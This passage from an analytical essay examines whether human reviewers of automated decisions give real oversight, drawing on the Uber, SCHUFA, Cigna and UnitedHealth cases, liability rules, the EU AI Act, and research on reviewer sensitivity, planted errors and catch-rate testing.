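The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the decision in April 2023. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court reasoned that Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act." Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and made a decision based on the conversation. *Uber judgment*, an account of the ruling by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, says the court found that Uber had decided three of the four cases solely by automated means and had infringed Article 22. The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing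 the account.

The two courts heard much the same account of the same employees, but the appeal court wanted evidence that the employees had influenced the decisions. Wisconsin differed even more sharply, because the sentencing judge's own word was enough there to show that the judge, not the score, had decided.

The Ola case concerned the company's calculations about its drivers, including a "fraud probability score" and an earnings profile. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), the district court became the first Dutch court to recognize a right to an explanation of a fully automated decision when it ordered Ola to provide one in 2021. The appeal court later granted most of the Uber and Ola drivers' requests, requiring the companies to disclose which factors they considered and roughly how much each one counted. Both companies had pleaded trade secrets, but the court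 thought that refusing all information was disproportionate, according to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers where one member had advised the drivers' lawyer.

Uber did not comply fully, and in October 2023 the district court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The money was for two drivers, from Britain and Portugal. The drivers' union, ADCU, reported that the judge had questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding the information. By then, Uber had given a third driver a sufficient explanation, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023).

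The rulings also let institutions use a human as a shield. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, points out that the appeal court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. If an employee really makes the final decision, the driver loses that right, even where an algorithm's advice was crucial. Metikoš prefers the Austrian regulator's approach, which in 2020 granted an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated. In the fourth driver's case, the interview is evidence that a person took part, but it doesn't show that the person was right to believe the fraud program, and a driver in that position still needs to know what the program found.

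### An €825 million fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber just under €825 million, the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares, and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention." The Dutch authority's deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

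Uber disputes this. It told Sterling that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent removals, and that in 2021 it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and there is no final judgment yet. A Swiss digital-rights group is preparing a class action for the drivers.

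The size of the penalty affects whether real review is worth paying for. Suppose a company makes a million decisions a year, and ten more minutes of an employee's time on each would cost €5. Rubber-stamping then saves €5 million a year, so a €584,000 penalty would not deter the company even if it came every year. An €825 million fine would deter it if the annual chance of being fined exceeded about 0.6 percent. That is a low threshold, but the regulator issued this fine four years after the conduct ended, and a court may still reduce or cancel it.

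### When the score is the decision

A company can also try to rely on a human who works for somebody else. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates scores that banks use to decide on loans. An applicant whom a lender had turned down asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but would not reveal how much each factor counted. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

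The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant the loan. Otherwise, the court reasoned, applicants would have no way to get an explanation. The bank could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced it, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it because it had not made a decision. The court built on this ruling in the later case of the Austrian phone customer, which concerned how good such an explanation must be.

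A bank employee who signs whatever the score suggests therefore no longer protects the agency that produced the score. This answers one of Green's complaints, that vendors escape responsibility by pointing to the people who use their products. But an applicant cannot prove from a single refusal that a bank draws strongly on scores. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, and only someone with access to many decisions could establish that. The bank can also avoid the rule by having its staff give more weight to other information, such as the applicant's income. The rule has improved the decision if they do this. To check the bank's claim that they do, a court needs the kind of evidence that Uber failed to produce.

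### Physicians who sign denials

When American health insurers deny care on medical grounds, they usually say that a physician made the decision. In 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna physicians had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months through a system that let them sign denials in batches. It reported that they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna disputed the report and said that the system only sped up payment decisions on common, low-cost tests that patients had already received.

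Patients sued Cigna in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to go ahead. Their insurance plans said that a medical director would determine whether care was medically necessary. The judge thought that leaving that decision to an algorithm, as the patients alleged Cigna had done, conflicted with the plans' wording.

A similar suit in Minnesota concerns UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans and a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need nursing home care. The families of two deceased patients alleged that the insurer used the program's estimates in place of their doctors' judgment. They also alleged that 90 percent of its denials were wrong, but that figure comes from successful appeals, so it is not an error rate. UnitedHealth replied that the program only guides staff and that physicians make the coverage decisions.

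In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract survived because the plan documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Federal rules already required a suitable health professional to review such denials, but the families' case went forward because of the promise in the contract. A review requirement that only a regulator can enforce does little for patients if the regulator is not monitoring compliance. Both judges decided only which claims could proceed, not whether software had replaced the physicians.

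California strengthened its own rules in January 2025, when its Physicians Make Decisions Act took effect. The act forbids insurers to let an AI tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision. That person must consider, among other things, the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The act sets no minimum review time, but nobody can consider all of that in 1.2 seconds. State regulators can inspect the tools and penalize the insurers. The act generally doesn't cover Medicare Advantage patients such as those in Minnesota, because federal law governs their plans.

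### Who bore the consequence

People can also sue over automated decisions without a review mandate. In Michigan, workers whom MIDAS had falsely accused of fraud argued that the state had taken their money without due process. The state's supreme court ruled in 2022 that they could seek damages, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. Robodebt's victims relied on the debts being unlawful. Such claims work when the decision was plainly illegal. If Uber removes a driver over a fraud signal, the driver often cannot show that the decision was illegal, because only Uber knows what the signal was.

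| Dispute | Effect of citing a human | Who bore the consequence | Whether the claim needed a duty or promise of human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loomis | Helped the state win | Loomis | No, it rested on due process |
| Uber, three drivers | Failed on appeal | Uber | Yes, for the Article 22 claim |
| Uber, fourth driver | Helped Uber win | The driver | Yes |
| SCHUFA | Fails if the lender draws strongly on the score | SCHUFA, which can owe an explanation | Yes |
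| Cigna and UnitedHealth | Did not get the suits dismissed entirely | The insurers, if they lose | Largely, since the plans promised human decisions |
| Michigan | Little use, as the program made most findings alone | The state | No |

No reviewer was held liable in any of these cases. The drivers sued Uber, not its employees in Kraków, and the GDPR places the duty on the organization that controls the data. In Wisconsin, the only person who could be blamed was a judge, and American judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings.

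In other cases, reviewers do suffer consequences. In the Detroit facial recognition case, the police department disciplined two officers, which fits premise 4, but the consequences also reached the city. The arrested man, Robert Williams, sued both the city and one of the officers, a detective. In 2024 the city settled for $300,000 and agreed to a stricter rule for the whole department, under which officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone.

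In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, who investigators said had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, although federal investigators also criticized its safety culture. This case fits Elish's moral crumple zone more closely than any in the table, but it involved a person monitoring a moving car rather than an official reviewing a file.

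Professional bodies can hold reviewers responsible too. An Arizona appeals court held in 1997 that the state medical board could act against an insurer's medical director, a physician who had refused to approve a gallbladder operation. No algorithm was involved, and the physician had real power over the decision, so professional discipline seems fair in that case. A physician who signs thousands of denials a day might face the same board despite having done much less to decide each case.

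The families in the UnitedHealth case allege that the company disciplined and fired employees who departed from nH Predict's estimates. If that is true, employees risked their jobs by overriding the estimates, not by missing errors in them. Such punishment would explain a lot of rubber-stamping. Because it seldom becomes public, the absence of reviewers from the table is weak evidence that institutions treat them fairly.

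Removing the reviewer can shift blame to senior officials. In 2024 Australia's public service commission found that 12 current and former officials, two of them former department heads, had breached their code of conduct over Robodebt. A critic could say that these officials had no clerk to blame, because no clerk had signed off on the debts. But it took a Royal Commission to establish what the officials had done, and most faulty algorithms will never be investigated by one.

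### Liability that follows control

Some scholars would prevent scapegoating by making responsibility depend on what the reviewer could actually do. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, borrow a distinction from the theory of computation. They treat the person as an "oracle," an outside source that a program can consult while it runs, and ask whether the person's answer can change the result. This gives three arrangements:

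- **Trivial monitoring.** The person can stop the program but cannot otherwise affect its output. A driver may accept or ignore the one route that a navigation program offers.
- **Endpoint action.** The program does its work and then hands over to the person, who finishes the task, for example by choosing among several routes.
- **Involved interaction.** The program and the person exchange information repeatedly, and the person can influence the result at many points.

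Chiodo and colleagues argue that the law should recognize these differences when it assigns responsibility, since many failures are outside the person's control. They think involved interaction has the most potential to make a system reliable. It also makes the process less predictable and therefore harder to explain afterwards, so a court may struggle to determine who caused a particular mistake.

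The classification is useful because it is based on the system rather than the reviewer's job title, but it doesn't measure time. The clerk with three hundred files may have full power to change every result but too little time to use it. Melanie Fink, a law professor at Leiden, addresses this problem in her analysis of the human oversight required by the EU's AI Act. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, she considers the overseer's authority, understanding of the system, and working environment. She says officials who are formally accountable but lack the time or understanding to influence a decision have been set up for failure.

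Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already applies the principle to cars. The person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives while an authorized system is in control. The company behind the system answers to the regulator instead. The person becomes responsible again only after the system has signaled them to take over and given them time to do so.

A similar rule for benefits offices would hold the agency responsible for any error in a file that the clerk had only 96 seconds to read. A clerk who ignored a payslip despite having an hour to review the file and the power to change the result could face ordinary discipline. The rule would also have to protect overrides made in good faith, because reviewers who get into trouble for wrongly overruling the machine, but never for wrongly agreeing with it, have a strong incentive to agree.

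### Wording that shields and wording that binds

A mandate shields an institution most when the institution can comply just by showing that a person was involved. The British rule for the intelligence services is an extreme example, since it requires only that a human have an opportunity to influence the decision. The test in Loomis, that a score must not be "determinative," is nearly as weak, because the only evidence of what determined a decision may be the decision-maker's own word. A bare ban on "solely" automated decisions can either shield an institution or expose it. The two Amsterdam courts applied the same article to the same employees and reached opposite results. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) examines whether a human's mere presence implies accountability under EU law or is largely symbolic, and the answer seems to depend on how much proof a court demands.

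Mandates are better at holding institutions to account when they describe the reviewer's task, as California's does, and place the duty on the institution. The institution should also have to prove compliance with records of the time spent on each file, the evidence consulted and the number of outputs changed. Such records can reveal an inadequate review, for example through an average of 1.2 seconds per file, but they can't prove that a review was good. The affected person also needs a way to enforce the duty, because the families in Minnesota would have had little left of their case without the promise in their contracts.

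People should keep the right to an explanation when a human takes part in the decision. If they lose it, a company that adds a conscientious reviewer has to disclose less than one that lets the machine decide alone, and the person affected has less evidence to take to court if the reviewer was wrong. Lawmakers could avoid this by extending the reasoning in SCHUFA, so that people can demand an explanation of any score that strongly influenced a decision, whether or not a human made the final call.

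## Whether better design of the reviewer's job answers the critique

Some defenders accept that premise 1 of the false-assurance critique describes many of today's reviewers, but they blame how the job is designed, as with the clerk who has three hundred files a day. Their defense depends on whether anyone knows how to design a better job and whether agencies would pay for it.

### What an effective reviewer needs

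Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a reviewer can reliably reduce the risks of an automated system only under four conditions:

- **Causal power.** The reviewer can change the result. A stop button that does not work fails this condition, and so does a right to override that the office ignores in practice.
- **Epistemic access.** The reviewer knows enough about the case and the system to notice a problem, and knows what to do about it.
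- **Self-control.** The reviewer is alert and can act on a decision once it is made. A job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander fails here.
- **Fitting intentions.** The reviewer wants to do the job properly and has no conflicting interest.

A reviewer needs authority, information, time, skill and a motive. The EDPS adopts much the same conditions and assigns most of the work of meeting them to the employer. It recommends secure jobs, enough time for each decision, training that includes cases the system got wrong, and freedom for reviewers to override the system without fearing for their careers.

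Formal authority is the easiest of these to provide, but it has little effect by itself. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used a program that sorted job seekers into three groups, each entitled to different help. Advisers could change the program's choice, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

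A reviewer's motives are harder to design. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from a system without that feature. According to the EDPS, the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer who is able to correct discrimination may therefore not do so if the employer seems not to mind it.

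Some evidence on motive is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts in their own field, whereas several of the nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate how readily professionals follow a machine, although thirteen studies are too few to settle the question.

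### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider of such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must enable them to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the Commission's *Article 26* page.

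These articles cover authority, information and skill. Neither mentions time or caseload, though a court could decide that "support" includes them. Sterz and colleagues find almost nothing in the articles that corresponds to fitting intentions. They also point out that Article 14 calls for overseers to understand the system's output but does not mention its input. An official can fully understand the refusal and still miss the error if they do not know that the program counted a lodger's wages as household income. Green's review of the research showed that awareness of automation bias is also a weak remedy.

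Articles 14 and 26 don't require a person to check each decision, and they give the affected person no right to ask for a reviewer. They require individual checks only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

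Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A benefits agency could therefore run an old program for more than three years without meeting Article 14, and a private lender could do so indefinitely without significantly changing its program's design. The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a page updated in October 2026, only one harmonized standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it concerns quality management.

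### Sensitivity and threshold

Better conditions can change a reviewer's results by changing their sensitivity or their threshold, which signal detection theory treats separately. Suppose wrong outputs look more suspicious to the reviewer on average, but some wrong ones look fine and some correct ones look odd. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer's suspicion distinguishes wrong outputs from correct ones. The threshold is how suspicious an output must look before the reviewer overrides it. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this theory to people who oversee AI.

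*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual formula for sensitivity, written *d′*:

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false override rate)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A *d′* of zero means the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones.

If a reviewer overrides 2 percent of correct outputs, that rate corresponds to −2.05 on the bell curve. Adding *d′* gives the point that corresponds to the catch rate. With a *d′* of 1, that point is −1.05, and the catch rate is about 15 percent. With a *d′* of 2, it is −0.05, and the catch rate is about 48 percent. The table applies these rates to a machine that is wrong in 10 percent of cases and to one that is wrong in 1 percent.

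| Sensitivity (*d′*) | Catch rate | Final errors if the machine errs in 10% | Final errors if the machine errs in 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 10.3% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 48% | 7.0% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 83% | 3.5% | 2.2% |

With the weaker machine, doubling the reviewer's sensitivity from 1 to 2 makes the reviewer useful rather than harmful. With the better machine, even the reviewer who catches 83 percent of errors more than doubles the total number of errors, because that reviewer also wrongly changes 2 percent of the correct outputs, and these outnumber all the machine's mistakes.

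That reviewer should override less. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best threshold for someone with a *d′* of 2 is so high that they would override only about 15 outputs in 10,000. They would correct about 10 of the 100 errors and add about 5, leaving 95. A good reviewer of a very accurate machine would therefore look almost exactly like a rubber stamp, and the reviewer's salary would buy five fewer errors in 10,000 cases. The prospects improve if a missed error does five times the harm of a needless override. The best threshold then catches 31 percent of the errors and spoils 0.6 percent of the correct outputs, which reduces the total harm by nearly a fifth. (These sums assume bell curves of equal width, which real suspicion may not follow.)

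Telling reviewers to be more critical mostly changes their threshold for rejecting a decision, while giving them information the machine lacked, such as a payslip, makes them better at telling right decisions from wrong ones. An experiment that counts only caught errors cannot distinguish these effects, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* warns that such a test rewards suspicion. Overall accuracy can also hide a change in threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that an AI recommendation alters how much evidence people require before deciding, and therefore which errors they make. When a design presented evidence about possible answers without recommending one, people's thresholds stayed close to those of people working without AI.

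### Deciding before seeing the output

A high risk score makes people notice the facts that fit it, so many researchers suggest that reviewers should reach their own view before they see the score. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient, and a simulated AI gave advice. Some participants had to choose before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who got the advice immediately with an explanation. However, they liked the system less, and the approach mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

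Having reviewers decide before they see the machine's output reduces automation bias, but it may make them trust their own judgment too much. The Douglas County teams were also supposed to judge each report first, and they looked for faults only in scores that contradicted them. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study already trusted themselves too much, and committing to a decision early could have made them harder to correct. Deciding first also takes as long as doing the job without a machine, so an agency that automated to save time will dislike it.

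If the office logs both the answer a reviewer gives before seeing the machine's and the final one, an auditor can see how often the machine changed a reviewer's mind and whether the change was for the better. The rate of agreement alone is much harder to interpret. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish program that estimates the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the program's recommendation in 95 percent of cases, but the officers might have agreed with it after careful thought or accepted it without any.

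Another possible check is a second reviewer, and the EDPS describes a version in which two people judge the same case without knowing each other's answer. Suppose each reviewer has a *d′* of 2 and a false override rate of 2 percent, and the machine errs in 10 percent of cases. If either reviewer can override the machine, the final error rate falls from 7.0 percent with one reviewer to 6.3 percent. If both must agree to override, it rises to 7.7 percent. Even the better rule doubles the reviewing work for a small improvement, which would be smaller in practice because two people from the same office tend to miss the same things.

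### Planted errors

People tend to miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and others asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer checking a machine that is usually right faces the same difficulty, because the machine's errors are rare.

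A field experiment with recruiters suggests that better AI can make people less attentive. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, with AI advice of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application, followed the advice more automatically and judged the applicants less accurately than those with the weaker AI, who stayed alert and learned when to disagree with it. An agency therefore cannot assume that reviewers who caught half the errors of last year's program will catch half the errors of a better one.

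To address this problem, airport X-ray software occasionally inserts an image of a weapon into a picture of a real bag, then shows the screener whether they found it. The EDPS recommends this technique to keep reviewers engaged. A benefits office could similarly give reviewers some fictitious files, each with a known mistake, provided it removed them before anyone received a letter or a payment.

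Wolfe and others later tested ways to help people find rare targets. They found that rarity had changed the volunteers' threshold and not their sensitivity, and several attempts to correct the threshold failed. Short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback did work, and the improvement lasted when targets became rare again. A lower threshold also produces more false alarms. That tradeoff is worthwhile for an airport, because a missed bomb is far worse than an unnecessary bag search, but it is worthwhile for a benefits office only if wrongful refusals matter much more than the wrongful payments that needless overrides would cause.

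Planted files should include both errors and correct outputs that look strange. Otherwise reviewers learn that anything unusual is a test and that the right response is to override it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends this mix for tests of how well people check AI's work.

### Explanations that help and explanations that mislead

Explanations are the most popular intervention, and their results are among the most disappointing. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, some with a program's recommendation and an explanation of it. When the recommendation was wrong and the explanation was limited but easy to follow, the clinicians' choices were significantly less accurate.

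The EDPS also cites work by Helena Vasconcelos and others, who found that explanations can reduce overreliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain from a correct answer. Explanations plausibly help when they make an output easier to check, which would account for the mixed results. A reviewer who reads only "The applicant's household income exceeds the limit" has nothing to test, but one who reads "Household income includes 600 a month from J. Smith, whom the tenancy agreement lists as a lodger" knows which document to open and will probably see the mistake.

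The timing and layout of the information also matter. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted from documents. Both what they learned before the task and how the information appeared during it significantly affected how well they found errors. An office can therefore test alternative screens cheaply before it hires anyone.

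### Fewer files, and better chosen ones

The obvious remedy for the clerk with 96 seconds per file is more time, but there is little direct evidence on how caseload affects the share of errors reviewers catch. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2012 review by Goddard and others finding that workload affects how people respond to automated advice, and the EDPS cites aviation research in which time pressure worsened automation bias. Fewer files would therefore probably help, but an agency can't work out from these findings how many are too many.

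*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes how reviewers experienced a heavy caseload. In workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak or to concentrate on borderline grades. The study recorded participants' experiences but did not measure whether their preferred methods caught more errors.

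Selective referral builds this preference into the system by sending a person only the cases the system is least sure about. Suppose a program decides 300 claims and gets 30 wrong. A clerk with a *d′* of 2 who checks them all at the usual threshold leaves about 21 errors. Now suppose the program refers only 30 uncertain claims, which include 15 of the errors. Because half of these outputs are wrong, the clerk should override much more readily, catching 84 percent of the errors and wrongly changing 16 percent of the correct outputs. That leaves about 5 errors among the referred claims and 15 among the rest, or 20 in total. The clerk leaves slightly fewer errors while reading a tenth of the files, and could use the time saved to telephone the claimants.

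MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 80,000 women, used a related design. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the trial, an AI system sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, who could also see its findings. Early results published in 2023 showed that this reduced the reading workload by 44 percent and found about six cancers per 1,000 women, compared with five under the usual method. The trial supports moving radiologists' attention toward difficult cases, but it did not test leaving the easy ones to a machine, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

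Sterz and colleagues describe a version for tasks with several possible answers. The program produces a set of answers that very probably contains the right one. If the set has only one answer, the program decides; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, people who chose from the set were more accurate than people who chose freely.

Referral works only if the claims the program marks as uncertain are the ones it gets wrong. If the 30 referred claims contained just 3 of the 30 errors, even a perfect clerk would leave 27 errors uncorrected. Robodebt's averaging formula applied the same unlawful rule to everyone, and a program that assigns high confidence to the results of a bad rule will refer none of them. The EDPS lists the belief that systems will hand over unusual cases as a false assumption about automation. An office that uses referral should therefore also send its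 reviewers a random sample of the claims that the program did not refer.

### Choosing reviewers and preserving their skill

Since reviewers differ a great deal, an agency might keep only the good ones. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and members of the public responded to advice from an AI system. The cadets followed incorrect advice 3.9 percent of the time, and the public did so 9.0 percent of the time. But the cadets were no more likely than the public to accept correct advice, so they were better at only half of a reviewer's job. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the cadets' training from the effect of the academy's admissions choices.

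In the bail study, individual judges' records were too imprecise to identify the few who improved on the algorithm. Where the right answer is known, planting errors for reviewers to catch would make good reviewers easier to identify. A hundred planted errors per reviewer would measure a catch rate near one half to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to distinguish an excellent reviewer from a poor one but not to rank a whole office. The agency would also need each reviewer's false override rate, or it would promote the people who override most readily, whether or not the decisions are wrong.

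A skilled reviewer may lose that skill over time. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and others reported on experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system for spotting precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Before the system arrived, the doctors found growths in 28 percent of patients. Afterwards, in the procedures they still did without AI, they found them in 22 percent. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something other than the AI may explain the decline, but a drop of that size in a skill the doctors had used for years is worrying.

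Individual reviewers' sensitivity falls as they lose skill. Agencies that automate will eventually run out of people who, like many of the Allegheny hotline workers, learned the job without a score. Officials could keep in practice by deciding some cases on their own, much as pilots practice flying by hand. This would take time, and unaided officials would decide some claims that the machine might have decided more accurately. The office could at least use those decisions to compare its staff with the program.

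### Making it less costly to disagree

Even a reviewer who correctly believes that the machine is wrong may follow its advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker who faces extra personal consequences, such as an audit or public criticism, for a mistake made against the machine's advice.

Suppose a caseworker considers wrongful payments and wrongful refusals equally bad. Without advice, the caseworker should refuse a claim if the chance that the claimant is ineligible exceeds one half. Let *R* be the harm of a wrongful refusal, *P* the harm of a wrongful payment and Δ the extra price of paying wrongly after the program recommended refusal. The caseworker now refuses if the chance of ineligibility exceeds

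*R* / (*R* + *P* + Δ)

If all three are equal, the threshold falls to one third. Suppose the caseworker thinks a claimant is 40 percent likely to be ineligible. The caseworker would pay the claim without the recommendation but refuses it with one, while still believing that the claim is probably good. In the model, the 40 percent already takes the program's advice into account, so the refusal comes entirely from fear of the consequences.

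McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the program should less often recommend the option that caseworkers find harder to override, and should give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. Withholding a recommendation loses some information, but it leaves the caseworker free to act on what they know. Their argument is mathematical and they did not test it on real officials, but they cite a study by Alex Albright which found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks in bail decisions.

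The effort it takes to correct an error also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra effort. An office that lets reviewers agree with one click but asks for a written justification of every override also makes correcting harder than agreeing, and its claimants bear any errors left uncorrected. Sterz and colleagues expect accountability to make reviewers more careful in general, but they warn that people who must report each override may stop overriding when they cannot easily explain their doubts.

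*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a reason for agreement as well as for disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Requiring a reason either way removes the bias toward agreement by making every decision slower. However, reviewers could reuse the same reason for many files unless the auditors check whether the reasons fit the files.

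### What good design costs, and who still takes the blame

Critics can accept all these results and still reply that a legislature has to judge review as agencies will actually provide it. At 16 minutes per file, the three hundred files would need ten clerks instead of one. Having clerks decide first removes most of the time saved by automation, and someone has to write the planted errors. An agency that bought a program to reduce its staff is unlikely to do any of this voluntarily. The critics are right about the incentives, except in the case of selective referral, which can improve review while reducing the work.

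The other part of the critics' reply is about blame. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), who generally favor human oversight, warn that badly designed oversight gives people the responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. A better-designed job might solve this. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the result, and an effective reviewer is a responsible one who also has the right intentions. In their view, improving the job makes it fairer to hold the reviewer accountable.

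Better job design also makes the reviewer a more convincing scapegoat. A reviewer with a *d′* of 2 and a false override rate of 2 percent will miss about half of the program's errors even at their best. After a scandal, the agency can point out that the reviewer had training, authority and enough time, and the public may not ask why the program made the error. Sterz and colleagues allow for shared responsibility, so the reviewer's share need not reduce the agency's, but no change to the reviewer's screen or caseload will make an agency admit its part. The EDPS recommends investigating each failure as an accident with several causes, including the tools and procedures the reviewer had. Whether that happens depends on the agency's managers and on liability rules. Job design therefore answers premise 1 much better than premise 4.

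### A catch rate as a condition of use

Defenders can answer the complaint that good design is rare by proposing a legal requirement. An agency could not rely on individual review until it had shown, with its own staff and program, that the reviewers catch enough errors and wrongly change few enough correct outputs. Johann Laux, whose ideas the EDPS summarizes, would have organizations publish the results of such tests. Green already wants agencies to justify any planned review with evidence, so on this point the defenders would be adopting a critic's idea.

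The test can work with 600 files. If an agency mixes 100 wrong outputs with 500 correct ones and gives them to its reviewers without announcing the test, the reviewers might catch 48 of the wrong outputs and mistakenly override 10 of the correct ones. Chance alone could move the catch rate by about ten percentage points either way and the false override rate by a little over one. That is precise enough to approve these reviewers for a program that errs in 10 percent of cases and to reject them for one that errs in 1 percent, if all errors count equally. Reading the files at five minutes each would take 50 hours, divided among the whole staff. Preparing a reliable answer for each file would take longer: 15 weeks for one investigator, at an hour per file.

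*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares this kind of testing with the checklists that auditors use for most product rules. A checklist might cover whether the reviewer has had training and whether there is a stop button. It is cheap, but an office can tick every box while its reviewers miss every error. Tests need specialists, their results may not carry over to another office, and nobody has settled how often to repeat them when the software or the staff changes. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, using tests where the checklist gives no clear answer. They also worry about small companies that could not afford much testing. But a benefits agency that issues thousands of refusals a week could not easily justify skipping a test because it would take one investigator 15 weeks.

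If reviewers failed the test, Green and the defenders would disagree again. Green would see the failure as a reason not to rely on review, and perhaps not to use the algorithm at all. A defender would want the agency to improve the reviewer's job and try again, and to suspend the machine's refusals in the meantime. If the program errs so rarely that no reviewer could pass, the agency would have good grounds to drop routine approval, though people who object with new facts would still need someone to hear them.

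Tests of this kind also need an agreed right answer. Langer and colleagues note that fairness has several definitions and that no system can satisfy them all at once, so an examiner cannot simply mark a reviewer's decision as fair or unfair. An agency could plant a file in which a claimant missed an appointment because of a funeral, and check whether the reviewer noticed. But the law leaves it to the reviewer to judge whether to excuse the absence, so the test could not mark that decision right or wrong.
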